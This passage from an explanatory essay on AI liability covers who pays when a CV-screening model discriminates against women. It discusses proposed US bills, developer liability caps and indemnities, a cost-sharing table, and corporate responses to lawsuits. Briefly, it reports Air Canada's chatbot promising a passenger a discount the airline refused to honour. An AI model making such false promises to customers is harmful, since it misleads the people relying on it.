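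The CLAIM Act would make the party that can change the weights pay, and a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it followed normal practice. But the Act covers agents, and a product that only scores CVs may not count as one. Because the draft was written with rogue agents in mind, it also may not treat a lost job as a harm. The Act is more likely to become law since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though President Trump could still veto it.

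Two bills from 2025 would assign the cost in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act covers software that helps make decisions, which should include a CV screener. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misusing a system or altering it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The RISE Act would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for the AI advice they rely on, provided that developers published their models' specifications. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that this would let professionals make informed choices, PYMNTS reports. A specification might help them avoid a bad model, but it would not help them correct one.

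### How contracts move the cost

Developers' contracts often include a liability cap, a limit on how much one company will pay the other. They may also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other company's costs if someone sues it.

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic each capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies promised to defend customers against claims that a model infringed someone's intellectual property, but neither made a similar promise about discrimination. A vendor could therefore call on the developer if a publisher sued it over copyright, but not if a rejected applicant sued it for discrimination. OpenAI's terms from late 2023 also required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from the applications they built.

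Usage policies can also change who pays. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. This is a sensible safeguard, but if the employer rejects 1,490 people without anyone reading their CVs, the vendor may have broken its contract with the developer and be unable to claim money from it.

Developers give some notice of changes. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A vendor can learn from this notice when it must switch models, but not whether the next version will shortlist fewer women.

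Suppose the employer in the hiring case settles for £450,000, to be shared among all 790 rejected women. That is £5,000 for each of the roughly 90 places that women lost. The employer pays the vendor £60,000 a year, and the vendor pays the developer £20,000. The table shows who bears the cost under three sets of terms, assuming that each company claims as much as its contract allows.

| Terms | Employer | Vendor | Developer |
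|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees | £390,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| Each customer indemnifies its supplier | £450,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Suppliers pay according to their share of the measured gap | £0 | £112,500 | £337,500 |

The last row uses the averages from the vendor's tests, in which three-quarters of the improvement in the impact ratio came from replacing the model and the rest from removing the prompt. With the caps, the developer pays less than 5% of the settlement.

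The caps also affect whether a repair makes financial sense. Suppose 50 vendors have the same dispute with the developer, and correcting the model would cost £2 million. With a cap of £20,000 per vendor, the developer owes at most £1 million, so paying is cheaper than repairing. If it had to pay according to its share, it would owe about £16.9 million. Even if a court correctly decides who caused the harm, a contract signed years earlier could remove the developer's financial reason to repair the model.

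Some laws limit contract terms that shift liability. The EU's directive forbids a manufacturer to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, but larger companies can still shift the cost between themselves. Colorado's new law goes further and voids terms that make one company cover another's liability for the other company's own discrimination. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void any business contract that passes a frontier developer's liability to someone else. Developers might then raise prices to cover the risk they kept, so the vendor and the employer would pay a little more every year. The developer would save money by making fewer biased models.

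### What companies do when they have to pay

Most of the evidence on whether liability leads to repairs comes from individual cases, and companies have often responded in other ways.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Days later, the technology site Ars Technica could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website. Removing the chatbot stopped the false promises but also took it away from anyone who had found it useful. Schneier wants companies to bear this liability, but accepts that it could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unworkable.

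Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about two months before it agreed to settle the lawsuits. This changed the product, but it excluded the people at risk instead of making the chatbot safe for them. Politicians and the press were also criticising the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change.

A settlement can include repairs if the claimants are strong enough to insist on them. In August 2026, eight days into a trial over harm to children on its social networks, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to limit teenagers' use at night, add parental controls, verify ages and let an independent auditor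 check its compliance. Meta owns the whole product, so it could promise these changes without asking a supplier.

Suing suppliers can lead them to leave a small market instead of improving their product for it, as happened with medical implants. Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued the large chemical company that had supplied its raw material. Several suppliers then stopped selling plastics for permanent implants, which had earned them very little. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new patents for implants fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics hardly changed.

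A developer that earns £20,000 a year from a hiring vendor might likewise forbid customers from using its model in recruitment. The comparison isn't exact, because the plastic was a standard material that worked well in other products, whereas a model that marks down women's CVs has a fault its developer could try to correct. Withdrawal is also less likely if the same correction would help the developer's other customers.

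Meta's settlement suggests that applicants could ask the vendor for more than money. They could ask it to publish its impact ratio every year and to have an outside auditor test each new version of the language model before any employer uses it. The vendor could do both without access to the model's weights, and if a version failed the test, it could buy from another developer. The first developer would then lose the vendor's business, and a liability cap wouldn't protect it from that loss.
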